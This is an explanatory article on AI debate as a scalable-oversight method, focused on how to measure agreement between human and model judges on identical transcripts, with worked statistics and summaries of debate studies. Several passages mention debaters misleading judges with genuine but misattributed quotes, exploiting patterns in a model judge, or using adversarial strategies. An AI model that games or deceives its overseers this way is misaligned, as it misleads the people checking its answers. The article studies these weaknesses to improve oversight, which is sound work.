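# Measuring agreement between human and model verdicts on identical debate transcripts

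## What does it mean for a human and a model to judge the same debate?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot answer alone. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do reads the arguments and picks an answer. In most experiments the judge is a language model, because human judges are slow and expensive, although the verdict that matters is often a person's. Judge transfer is the degree to which results found with a model judge also hold with a human judge. The direct way to study it is to give a human and a model the same debate transcript, the fixed written record of both sides' arguments, and compare their verdicts.

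### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described debate as a zero-sum game with a human judge. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of objection and reply until they reach a statement the judge can assess unaided, so the judge doesn't have to weigh every fact about both places.

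The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, a debater does best by telling the truth persuasively, and training on the judge's verdicts should produce honest models. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. They support it with an analogy from complexity theory, in which optimal debaters let a polynomial-time judge settle any question in PSPACE (problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory), whereas judging answers directly reaches only the smaller class NP. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) noted that the original framework assumes an honest debater who can simulate a deterministic system for exponentially many steps, and they designed protocols that need only polynomially many. A later paper, *When Honesty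 is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), came out of a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

In the 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues also suggested training a model to predict the human's verdict and letting it judge most debates, because human time is limited. They argued that this predictor could be less capable than the debaters, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. They proposed checking the predictor by showing the same debate to it and to a human.

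Later experiments support the worry about cost. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used over a thousand hours of paid annotator time. Because people remember what they read, no annotator could judge two questions about the same story, which left 200 usable questions for human trials. Models can reuse a question set indefinitely. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, replaced human judges with language models to cut cost and speed up iteration, and made about five million model calls across nine tasks. Training requires even more judgements. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, rewarded each speech by the confidence a model judge could be expected to have in the speaker's side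 at the end of the debate, so every reward required a judgement.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues envisaged a model judge that learns from human verdicts and predicts them. Khan and colleagues, like Kenton and colleagues, mostly prompted general-purpose language models to find the correct answer, without training them on anyone's verdicts. Arnesen and colleagues came closer to the 2018 idea by further training GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model of 2023, on human judgements from two earlier studies. Disagreement with the human is an error if the model is meant to predict the human's verdict, but a prompted judge may disagree because the human was wrong.

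### One debate, from question to verdict

An experiment needs a judge who knows less than the debaters and a question whose answer the researchers know. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got both from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Only the debaters read the text. The texts are public-domain science fiction stories, so general knowledge hardly helps the judge guess the answer. The researchers kept only hard questions, which most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and all readers got right with unlimited time. From each question's four options, they kept the correct answer and the wrong answer that annotators found most plausible.

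Khan and colleagues used this design with language models as debaters. Their debates last three rounds. In each round, the two debaters see the earlier rounds and then write simultaneously, up to 150 words each. The judge therefore reads at most 900 words about a story of roughly 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

One question from their human trial asks who Teena is and what role she plays in the first two chapters. In both answers, she is Eddie's friend and neighbour and joins him on a hike. In answer A, the correct one, they prospect for radioactive ore, find none and have lunch. In answer B, Eddie teaches her about isotopes along the way. Debater A opens with lines about searching the hills and eating sandwiches. Debater B quotes Eddie explaining what happens inside a uranium pile and places this on the hike. In the second round, A replies that this conversation takes place later,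 over dinner, and quotes Teena's mother asking what a radioisotope is. B quotes more of Eddie's lecture and calls the hike an educational journey. By the third round, A is repeating the timeline, and B falls back on the claim that Teena is learning throughout the story. The human judge chose A with 85% confidence because the isotope conversation seemed to take place at dinner.

A program checks the quotes. It strips punctuation and capital letters from each one, searches the story for the same string, and marks the quote as verified or unverified. The judge's instructions are to trust only verified quotes. Without some such check the design would collapse, since a debater could invent a rival story that the judge had no means of contradicting. (Irving and colleagues had made the same point about a coin flip: there is no use debating heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin.)

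The check establishes that the words occur in the story, but not who speaks them or when. Another debate in the trial was about what a character called Paul is doing in Tangier. In the story, two visitors to Earth compare jobs, one looking for meat and the other scouting for thrill-seeking tourists. Each debater quoted a genuine line and attributed it to Paul, but neither included the surrounding text that would have identified the speaker. The human judge chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence.

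A model judge receives the question, the two answers and the transcript with its quote markings, and is instructed to weigh the arguments before writing A or B. Khan and colleagues measured the model's confidence using the probabilities it assigned to those two letters. Human judges entered a probability themselves, in steps of five points between 5% and 95%. The interface did not accept 50%, so every human judge had to favor one answer.

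### Consultancy

To measure what the opposing debater contributes, Michael and colleagues used a baseline called consultancy, in which a single expert argues to the judge for one assigned answer, which is correct half the time. They doubled the consultant's length limits so that each round contained as much argument as a round of debate. The baseline is meant as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common technique that uses people's ratings of a model's outputs to train it. If the raters can't tell a true answer from a convincing one, the technique rewards convincing answers, and consultancy makes that danger explicit by requiring the consultant to defend the assigned answer even when it is false.

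Kenton and colleagues caution that consultancy is probably a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. The procedure also differs somewhat between studies. In Michael and colleagues' version, judges question the consultant, while Arnesen and colleagues removed the questions and had the consultant give two speeches. A gap between human and model judges in one version of consultancy may not appear in another.

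### Why the transcript has to be static

The original hidden-text debates were interactive. In Michael and colleagues' study, the judge wrote comments after each round, stated a probability that the debaters could see, and chose whether to continue. The judge's score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the judge's final probability on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge prolonged the debate. A judge who felt sure therefore had a reason to stop, and the debaters could aim their next speeches at any doubt the judge had expressed, so the finished transcript is partly the judge's work.

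Khan and colleagues ran static and interactive protocols. In their static debates, nobody interrupts, and a human reads the finished transcript and decides. In their static consultancies, GPT-4-Turbo asks the questions and the human only gives the verdict. In both interactive protocols, the human who gives the verdict also asks the questions.

A model that judges the transcript of a human-judged interactive debate also reads the human's questions, which can reveal the human's leaning. When Khan and colleagues trained a judge on the debates from Michael and colleagues, they deleted the human judge's last message because people had often written there that they were leaning towards one answer. They also found that GPT-4-Turbo's confidence was better calibrated (closer to the share of its verdicts that were correct) on interactive debates than on static ones, probably, they thought, because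 it could read the human's messages. Reading these messages would inflate the measured agreement by an unknown amount. If the model instead conducted its own interactive debate, its questions would draw out different arguments, and the two judges would no longer have read the same transcript.

Going static seems to cost little, at least on these questions: human accuracy was identical in static and interactive debate.

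Two judges can answer the same question after reading different debates, even under a static protocol. The platform in Khan and colleagues generated a new transcript for every human judge, even when judges had the same question and protocol. This matters because debaters are inconsistent. Among the debates that human judges got wrong, 67% involved poor use of evidence by the debater with the correct answer, and another run might have turned up the decisive quote. Comparing verdicts question by question therefore mixes differences between judges with differences in how well the debaters happened to argue. Khan and colleagues did give GPT-4-Turbo the transcripts their human judges had read, which allows a human–model comparison on identical text, but they had no two people judge the same transcript, so their data can't provide a baseline rate of human–human agreement.

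Some smaller mismatches can remain in a static design. Khan and colleagues had their model judges read each debate twice, with the answers swapped, to offset position bias, which is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Humans read only one randomly chosen order, so the strict comparison uses the model's verdict on that order. In static consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo may be both the questioner and the judge under test. The human and the model then read identical words, but the questions are of the kind the model itself would ask. Static debate is a cleaner test because it has no intermediary.

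### Agreement, accuracy and shared conclusions

Per-transcript agreement is the share of transcripts on which two judges give the same verdict, and measuring it requires no answer key. Accuracy compares each judge's verdicts with the known answers, and it puts only loose limits on agreement. In Khan and colleagues, human judges were right in 88% of debates and the best model judge in 76%. If both had judged the same 100 transcripts at those rates, the human would have made 12 errors and the model 24. They would have disagreed on 12 transcripts if the model was also wrong wherever the human was, and on 36 if they were never wrong on the same transcript. Agreement could therefore be anywhere from 64% to 88% with the same two accuracy figures.

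High agreement does not prove accuracy either. If the Tangier debate had misled the model as well as the human, they would have agreed on the wrong verdict.

Human and model judges can also lead a study to the same conclusion. Khan and colleagues found that both kinds of judge were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, by 88% to 78% for humans and 76% to 54% for the model, though the accuracies and the size of the gap differed. Kenton and colleagues report the same ordering on all nine of their tasks, but they used only model judges and list comparison with human judges as future work. Changing the debaters can also change the conclusion. Michael and colleagues, who also used human judges, found no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. This is another reason to hold the transcripts fixed before attributing a discrepancy to the judge.

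A human and a model can disagree on many transcripts and still reach the same overall conclusion if their disagreements cancel out. They can also reach different conclusions when agreement is high. In a hypothetical study of 100 debates and 100 consultancies, the two judges might agree on 90% of the 200 transcripts. If all 20 disagreements are consultancies that the model gets right and the human gets wrong, the model's consultancy accuracy is 20 points higher than the human's. If debate accuracy is ten points above consultancy accuracy with the human judge, it is then ten points below with the model.

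How much each of these matters depends on what the model judge is used for. A researcher choosing between protocols can tolerate scattered disagreements. Someone using the judge to label answers cares mainly about accuracy. When the judge is used to train debaters, each judgement affects what they learn, so disagreements on individual transcripts matter much more, particularly if they follow a pattern that a debater could learn to exploit.

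A human at 55% confidence and a model at 98% may pick the same answer, but a training scheme that uses the judge's confidence as the reward, like the one in Arnesen and colleagues, would treat those two judgements very differently. Verdicts from many debates can also be used to rank debaters by how often each one wins before a given judge. Human and model rankings may differ even when the two judges agree on most transcripts, because a few verdicts can change the order of closely matched debaters.

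## How is agreement on single transcripts calculated, and what counts as high?

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is per-transcript agreement, also called raw agreement, which is the share of transcripts with matching verdicts. Most debate experiments offer the judge two answers, so two judges who are both wrong must have picked the same wrong answer. In those experiments, raw agreement therefore equals the share of transcripts that both judges get right plus the share that both get wrong. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), which compares the error patterns of classifiers, defines it this way.

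Some agreement comes free. Two judges who toss coins will agree on about half of all two-answer debates. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would give and rescales the rest so that perfect agreement is 1:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the two judges reached their verdicts independently. To find *p*ₑ, one multiplies the shares of verdicts that the two judges place in each category and adds up the products, as Han, Titericz and colleagues did in *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a comparison of 54 language models with human graders. If the human picks answer A on 50% of transcripts and the model picks it on 60%, *p*ₑ is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative kappa means the judges agree less often than chance would predict.

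### What two accuracy figures imply

The 2024 accuracies from Khan and colleagues, 88% for humans and 76% for the best model judge, allow agreement anywhere from 64% to 88%, because two judges with accuracies *a* and *b* agree on at most 1 − |*a* − *b*| of two-answer transcripts and on at least |*a* + *b* − 1|. (The bounds are only an illustration here. The model also judged debates from a second, larger set of questions, so the two accuracies don't describe the same transcripts.)

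Within that range, one value has a special meaning. Suppose the judges' errors are independent, so that the model is no more likely to go wrong on a debate that misled the human than on any other. Expected agreement is then

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) = 0.88 × 0.76 + 0.12 × 0.24 ≈ 0.70.

So about 70% agreement follows from the accuracies alone, which means raw agreement mostly reflects accuracy. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, gives the same formula and notes that two observers who are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of items even if their errors are independent.

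This makes it risky to compare agreement figures for judge models from different years. If a newer model reached 95% accuracy on these debates and the humans stayed at 88%, agreement would have to fall between 83% and 93%, and would be 84% if their errors were independent. That is 14 points higher than the older model's figure, even though the newer model might be no more similar to the humans in which debates mislead it.

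### The same 80%, coded two ways

Now suppose that the two judges keep accuracies of 88% and 76% and agree on 80 of 100 debates. Only one set of counts fits those numbers:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human right | 72 | 16 | 88 |
| Human wrong | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 76 | 24 | 100 |

One way to calculate kappa is to code each verdict by side, as A or B. If each judge picks A half the time, *p*ₑ is 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60. The other way is to code each verdict as right or wrong. Then *p*ₑ is the 0.698 that the accuracies imply, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.698) / 0.302, or about 0.34.

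The verdicts and the raw agreement are the same in both calculations, but the chance baseline is different. Coding by side compares the human and the model with two judges whose verdicts are unrelated, as if each were tossing a coin. Coding by correctness compares them with two judges who have the same accuracies as they do but whose mistakes are unrelated. The figure of 0.34 therefore measures how much the human and the model make the same mistakes. In the table, the model is also wrong on 8 of the 12 debates that the human got wrong, where unrelated errors would have produced about 3.

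*Beyond accuracy* (2020) adapted kappa this way to compare the mistakes of people and image-recognition networks, and later work calls the measure error consistency. *More Accurate, Less Human* shows that it equals 2 Cov / (1 − *p*ₑ), where Cov is the covariance between the two judges' correctness. For the debates in the table, the covariance is 0.72 − 0.88 × 0.76 = 0.051, so error consistency is again 0.34.

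The two kappas diverge across the whole range that these accuracies allow:

| Raw agreement | Debates both judges get wrong, per 100 | Kappa by side | Kappa by correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% (lowest possible) | 0 | 0.28 | −0.19 |
| 70% (independent errors) | 2.9 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 80% | 8 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| 88% (highest possible) | 12 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Judges with unrelated errors still have a kappa of 0.40 when the coding is by side, because both usually find the correct answer. Coding by correctness has a different drawback, which *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) explains: a gap in accuracy between the judges limits how high kappa can be. Even a model that is wrong on every debate the human got wrong gets only 0.60, because it also makes 12 errors of its own. If exactly one judge is perfect, kappa by correctness is 0 regardless of the other judge's accuracy, and if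 both are perfect, it is undefined. A flawless model would agree with the 88% human on 88% of debates and have a kappa of 0.76 by side and 0 by correctness. As model judges improve, kappa by correctness depends on fewer errors, and it means little unless it is reported with both accuracies and its highest possible value.

*LAION-C* (2025), an image-recognition benchmark, reports error-consistency values between 0.15 and 0.45 for humans and vision models, and interprets them as a sign that people and machines still behave quite differently. A value of 0.34 would fall inside that range, but the tasks and accuracies are too different for a close comparison.

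The choice of coding depends on what the researcher wants to know. If the model's job is to predict a person's verdict, coding by side is the natural choice, and it is the only option when nobody knows the correct answer. If debaters will train against the model, coding by correctness is more informative because it shows whether the debates that fool the model also fool the human, though not why. *Beyond accuracy* argues that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for two judges to share a strategy, and gives the example of two sorting algorithms that always produce the same output by different steps. In a debate, a human might reject an answer because a quote comes from the wrong scene, while a model might reject it because the opponent supplied more verified quotes.

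Coding by side also depends on the researcher randomizing the position of the correct answer. If the correct answer were always A, "picked A" and "was right" would mean the same thing, and both calculations would give 0.34.

### Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1

Kappa is designed for two judges who have both given a verdict on every item. Human debate studies usually have several judges, each of whom reads only some of the transcripts. Krippendorff's alpha suits these studies because it allows any number of judges and missing verdicts. It is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It can also handle ordered ratings, where a small disagreement should count for less than a large one. Unlike kappa, alpha estimates chance from all the judges' verdicts pooled, but the results are usually close when two judges give each verdict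 at similar rates.

Gwet's AC1 is an alternative for data in which nearly all verdicts fall into one category. Kappa can then be low even though the judges almost always agree, because *p*ₑ is already close to 1. With two categories, AC1 has the same form as kappa but sets *p*ₑ to 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of verdicts in one of the categories. AC1 is a reasonable choice when nearly every judge rejects the proposition in most of the debates and the researcher wants to know how reliably two judges reach the same verdict. It is a poor choice for finding shared mistakes. In the 80% example with coding by correctness, AC1 is 0.72, but it would be 0.57 even if the errors were independent. When the sides are balanced, AC1 and kappa are both 0.60.

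Correlation can't replace these coefficients when judges give ratings or probabilities. In a hypothetical example from Han and colleagues, a model that scores every answer about 0.3 points lower than human graders do has a correlation of 0.95 with them but a kappa of only 0.45.

Researchers often translate kappa into words using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, on which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". On that scale, agreement in the 80% example is moderate if verdicts are coded by side and fair if they are coded by correctness. Because the label depends so much on the coding, it can't settle whether agreement is high, and a comparison with other humans is more useful.

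### The human–human baseline

If two people agree on 82% of a set of transcripts, a model that agrees with each of them on 80% matches them almost as often as they match each other, but it would fall well short if they agreed on 95%. The human–human baseline has to come from the same transcripts, because agreement depends heavily on how clear-cut the cases are.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) defines agreement between two types of judge as the probability that one randomly chosen judge of each type will agree on a randomly chosen question. The same definition applies when humans are compared with humans, except that the two judges must be different people. The judges choose the better of two chatbots' answers to questions from MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended, two-turn questions. With 58 human judges, mostly graduate students,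 and with ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with humans 85% of the time on the first turn, and humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. Agreement between GPT-4 and humans ranged from 70% to nearly 100%, depending on how far apart the two chatbots were in quality.

A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other if it picks the majority answer more consistently than an individual person does. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three humans who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, so human–human agreement is 1/3. A model that votes A agrees with two of the three humans, so its agreement is 2/3. If a share *q* of people pick the majority answer on every transcript, two random people agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², while a model that always picks the majority answer agrees with a random person with probability *q*. At *q* = 0.9, those are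 82% and 90%. In the MT-Bench data, individual humans agreed with the human majority 90% of the time, which Zheng and colleagues treat as the upper limit for any model. That limit is a little generous, since each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

Han and colleagues' classification allows for this possibility. Three experts graded each of 1,994 answers against a reference answer, and the average kappa between experts was 0.801. For each model, they calculated how many standard deviations its average kappa with the humans was from the average among the humans. They called models within one standard deviation "human-like" and models more than one standard deviation above the average "super-consistent", and they left open whether super-consistent models are more reliable or oversimplify. Three experts give only three human pairs, so the estimate of the standard deviation is unreliable.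 The experts also had the right answer, which a debate judge does not, so 0.801 is probably too demanding a target for debates.

Accuracy affects the baseline too. If their errors were independent, two humans who are each right in 88% of debates would agree on 79% of them, while one of these humans and the model, which is right in 76%, would agree on 70%. A nine-point gap between human–human and human–model agreement could therefore be due entirely to the model's lower accuracy. Allowing for accuracy can even reverse which pair agrees more. Suppose the humans agree with each other on 85% of debates and with the model on 80%. Kappa calculated on which side each judge chose is 0.70 for the two humans and 0.60 for a human and the model. Kappa calculated on whether each judge was correct is 0.29 for the two humans and 0.34 for a human and the model, so after allowing for accuracy, the model is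 slightly more likely than a second human to share the first human's mistakes.

How researchers select human judges can also affect measured agreement. Khan and colleagues kept 21 of 30 recruits, and to avoid selecting on the correct answers they relied on the quality of recruits' explanations and on agreement between recruits. Choosing people who agree is likely to raise any baseline later measured among them. People may also change their verdicts. When MT-Bench judges disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its reasoning. The judges called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Some measured disagreements therefore involve human verdicts that would change after the person saw the model's reasoning.

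### Replacing one human with the model

A more direct way to use the baseline is to replace one member of a group of human judges with the model and see whether agreement within the group falls.

Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025), in *Debatable Intelligence*, compared model and human ratings of 631 debate speeches, each rated from 1 to 5 by 15 people. They found pairs of people who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches and averaged the pairs' kappas. They then replaced each member of each pair in turn with a model and recalculated the average. Some models did as well as the humans they replaced, and some, such as Qwen-72B, did better. Each speech argued only one side, so the study didn't test picking a debate's winner. Kappa also depends on how scores are distributed, so a higher kappa doesn't always mean a more similar ranking. Strong models ranked speeches much as people did but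 gave lower scores overall. Llama-3.1-8B's ranking was further from the human one than that of the larger Llama-3.1-70B, but it had a higher kappa because its scores were distributed more like human scores.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a statistical test that gives a yes-or-no result on whether a model can replace human judges. The test requires at least three humans. It sets each one aside in turn and checks whether that person or the model better matches the remaining humans.

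When three humans judge a set of two-answer debates, the researcher sets one of them aside. On each transcript, the researcher then finds the share of the other two humans who agree with the model and the share who agree with the person set aside. Whichever of the model and the person has the larger share earns a point, and both earn one if the shares are equal. If the other two humans disagree with each other, any verdict matches exactly one of them, so the model and the person tie. The result therefore depends only on transcripts where the other two humans agree and the model and the person set aside give different verdicts.

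Suppose that on 15 of 100 transcripts the person agrees with the other two and the model doesn't, and that on 10 the model agrees with them and the person doesn't. The person earns a point on 90% of transcripts and the model on 85%. Because a model is cheaper than a person, Calderon and colleagues subtract an allowance, ε, from the person's rate before comparing them. A *t*-test determines whether the model's rate is significantly higher than this reduced rate. In this example, the model passes with ε = 0.2, which they used for experts (*t* = −3), but not with ε = 0.1, which they used for crowd workers (*t* = −1). The researcher repeats the test for each human, corrects for running several tests, and accepts the model if it passes against at least half of them.

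To compare models, Calderon and colleagues also average each model's point rate over all the humans. They prove that a model which always gives the majority verdict gets a perfect score. This is a limitation for debate, because if a misleading quote leads most people to the wrong verdict, a model scores best by giving that verdict too. A study with known answers can check for this separately by comparing accuracy.

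On expert votes from MT-Bench, none of the six models that Calderon and colleagues tried passed the test, even with ε = 0.2. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agrees with humans as much as humans agree with each other, but they used a different standard, comparing average rates with ties left out. Calderon and colleagues required a statistically reliable result against individual experts, using 120 comparisons, ties included, with only about two expert votes on each. Setting one expert aside usually left only one other to match, which is a noisy standard for both model and human. Failing the test means that the data didn't justify replacing the experts with the model, which is a weaker finding than that the model is worse.

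The test also assumes that the same people have judged the same items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption, so it would suit a debate study where each transcript has at least three human verdicts, but not from the same people each time. It repeatedly resamples the transcripts, draws three human verdicts for each, and replaces one of the three with the model's. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panel and for the mixed panel. The model passes if the mixed panel's alpha is reliably no lower than the all-human alpha minus a margin, which by default is 10% of the human disagreement (1 − alpha). If the humans' alpha is 0.60, the mixed panel's may drop to 0.56.

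Because the margin grows as humans disagree more, a model that answers at random can pass if human agreement is low enough. In simulations this happened only below an alpha of 0.1, and Omar and colleagues advise against using the test below 0.2. They tried it on 20 datasets with models that included Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, both from 2026. The dataset closest to debate judging covers persuasion, and the humans' alpha on it was 0.31. Replacing one human in three with a model lowered alpha to between 0.01 and 0.18, and no model passed.

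Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that the model and the humans share. On an image dataset with known labels, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. People were right 94% of the time on this dataset, so matching them was nearly the same as being right. Agreement with people would be weaker evidence of accuracy in debates designed to be hard for the judge.

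### When the model changes its verdict

Having a model judge each transcript in both orders, as Khan and colleagues did, is meant to account for position bias. For example, GPT-4 often changed its choice between two very similar chatbot answers when Zheng and colleagues swapped their order.

If the model picks different answers in the two orders, the scoring rule can change the agreement figure substantially. Suppose a model keeps its verdict on 80 of 100 transcripts, agrees with the human on 70 of those, and changes its verdict on the other 20. Agreement is 70% if every changed verdict counts as a disagreement, 80% if it counts as half an agreement, and 87.5% if the researcher drops those 20 transcripts.

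Zheng and colleagues count a changed verdict as a tie. That works on MT-Bench, where humans can also call a tie. Debate judges usually have to pick a winner, in which case a tie from the model can never match the human verdict.

The best main figure is the model's agreement with the human in the order the human read. If the researcher randomises that order and the human has no position bias, the model will match the human on about half of the verdicts that change when the order is swapped, and the expected figure in the example is again 80%. Zheng and colleagues describe a similar approach, in which positions are assigned at random and the bias averages out over many items, although individual verdicts remain noisy. Where the model's probabilities are available, the researcher can also average them over the two orders. If the model gives an answer 90% in one order and 30% in the other, the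 average is 60%, and the model's verdict is for that answer. This is a better estimate of how the model judges the arguments, but it comes from two readings, while the human had only one.

The swapped run can also reveal a position bias shared by the human and the model. If both favour whichever side comes first, they will agree more often than their reading of the arguments warrants. If agreement with the human is clearly lower when the model reads the swapped version, some of the original agreement came from that shared bias.

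Dropping changed verdicts is the hardest rule to defend, because models tend to change their verdicts on close cases, where humans are also likely to disagree. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 and humans agreed on 66% of 1,343 first-turn comparisons when ties were counted and GPT-4's changed verdicts were treated as ties. With ties and changed verdicts excluded, they agreed on 85% of the remaining 859. Human–human agreement also rose, from 63% to 81%, so a model's figure should be compared with a human baseline calculated under the same rule.

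## How often do humans and models pick the same winner?

In *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban, 2024), three students and GPT-4 judged the same 50 debates, and the students picked the same winner as GPT-4 81% of the time. Other researchers have shown people and models the same debates or speeches but reported accuracy, rating scores or a general remark about agreement. Their results still put limits on how often people and models can agree, and show that agreement varies with the kind of question.

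### Debates on open questions

To rank language models automatically, Moniri and colleagues had them debate 25 open questions, such as whether alternative energy can effectively replace fossil fuels, and had GPT-4 pick the winners. One model opens, the other replies for the opposite side, and after four rounds the second speaker closes. Each pair of models debates every topic twice, swapping places the second time. A model wins the topic only if it wins both debates.

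To check GPT-4's verdicts, the researchers asked three student volunteers to judge the 50 debates between Llama-2-13b and Llama-2-70b, two sizes of a model that Meta released in 2023. The students matched GPT-4 on 43, 41 and 38 debates, or 122 of 150 verdicts. Cohen's kappa would be about 0.6 if the students chose each model as the winner in the same proportion as GPT-4 did.

All three students judged the same debates, so Moniri and colleagues could have measured how often the students agreed with each other, but their short description of the experiment doesn't include this baseline. The students differed from GPT-4 on 7, 9 and 12 debates. If every verdict named a winner, two students who both differed from GPT-4 on a debate must have agreed with each other. Their average agreement with each other was therefore between 63%, if no two students differed from GPT-4 on the same debate, and 93%,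 if their differences overlapped as much as possible. GPT-4's 81% agreement with the students could be far above the human baseline or well below it.

The topics also have no correct answer, so nobody can check whether the students and GPT-4 were responding to the better argument, and GPT-4's results give some reason to doubt it. Llama-2-70b won both debates on 7 topics and Llama-2-13b won both on none. Unless GPT-4 declared draws, each model won once on the other 18 topics, which means that the same side of the question, speaking in the same order, won both times. GPT-4 may have found that side's case stronger, or it may have favoured the first or the last speaker. Either way, a student who held a common opinion about alternative energy could have matched many of GPT-4's verdicts without noticing which model argued better.

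With 50 debates, the margin of error on a single student's rate is about 11 percentage points in each direction. The debates were also all between the same two models, which were fairly evenly matched. In a more lopsided matchup, GPT-4 beat the much weaker Vicuna-7b on 24 of the 25 topics, and students would probably have agreed with GPT-4's verdicts more often on debates like those. Zheng and colleagues found that people and GPT-4 agreed more often on chatbot answers when one chatbot was much better than the other.

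### Agreement in debate and in consultancy

A second comparison used questions with known answers. Dan Valentine, who ran the human trial for Khan and colleagues, described it in a comment on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research. The team had its GPT-4 judge read the transcripts that Michael and colleagues collected in 2023, in which people did the arguing. GPT-4 was more accurate on the debates than on the consultancies, and its agreement with the human judges was also "much higher" in debate. Valentine gave no figure for either result, and the team left both out of the paper.

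Accuracy alone could produce a large gap of this kind. With the accuracies from the main experiments of Khan and colleagues, independent errors would produce about 70% agreement in debate but only 52% in consultancy. That is an 18-point difference even if the model is no more likely to err where the human did. (These accuracies come from transcripts that models wrote, so they only indicate the possible size of the effect.)

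Judges in consultancy can have low accuracy and still agree with each other. The consultant argues for the correct answer half the time, so two judges who believed every consultant would each be right 50% of the time and would agree on every transcript. If people and GPT-4 agreed much less in consultancy than in debate, one must often have believed a consultant whom the other didn't. A plausible reason is that no opponent points out the weak spots in the consultant's argument, so each judge has to rely on its own sense of what looks suspicious.

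The debates were interactive, which complicates the comparison because the human judges' comments may have revealed their leanings to GPT-4. Valentine didn't mention whether the team removed these comments from the transcripts. The debaters were also writing for a human reader, so high agreement on these transcripts might not carry over to debates written for a model. Valentine expected that debaters who knew their judge was a model would try strange adversarial strategies, and he considered the models of the time far more vulnerable to these than people are.

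### Scores for single speeches

Sternlicht and colleagues had far more human ratings, but for single speeches rather than debates. The 631 speeches come from an evaluation of Project Debater, a system that IBM built to compete against human debaters. Expert debaters gave 152 of them, and six automatic or partly automatic methods produced the rest. These methods ranged from generating the whole text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to collecting arguments that people had written. The speeches average 614 words. Raters scored how much they agreed that a speech was a good opening speech in support of its topic.

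The kappa in this study is weighted, so a large difference between two ratings counts more than a small one. Sternlicht and colleagues also calculated Kendall's tau, which compares how the model's scores and the average human scores order each pair of speeches. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Tau is less noisy than kappa because it uses all 631 speeches, while kappa uses only the smaller sets that two people had both rated.

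Across 23 models, both kappa and tau improved sharply at about 7 billion parameters. Above that size, more capable models did not always agree more with people. Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B, for example, had higher kappas than the more advanced GPT-4o. Tau followed size and capability more closely, although OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did poorly on it. When Sternlicht and colleagues asked the models to explain their scores, agreement rose slightly for most of the larger models and fell for some of the smaller ones, perhaps because the smaller models' answers became harder for the scoring program to read.

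The strong models' lower scores were concentrated in the GPT-2 speeches. Qwen-72B gave these an average of about 1.5, almost two points below the human average. It gave the expert debaters' speeches about 4, as people did, and the gap was smaller for speeches assembled from human-written arguments than for the GPT-2 speeches. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that strong models are more decisive and exaggerate the difference between good and bad speeches. They also note that averaging over 15 people smooths out extreme ratings. Averaging narrows the spread of scores, but it wouldn't by itself raise the mean for a whole category of speeches by two points.

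A harsh scorer can still pick the same winners as a lenient one. If the higher-scoring speech won, Qwen-72B and a typical person would both pick an expert's speech over one by GPT-2, though the gap between Qwen-72B's scores would be wider. Disagreement is more likely when the two speeches are similar in quality, which is usually the case when two copies of one model debate each other.

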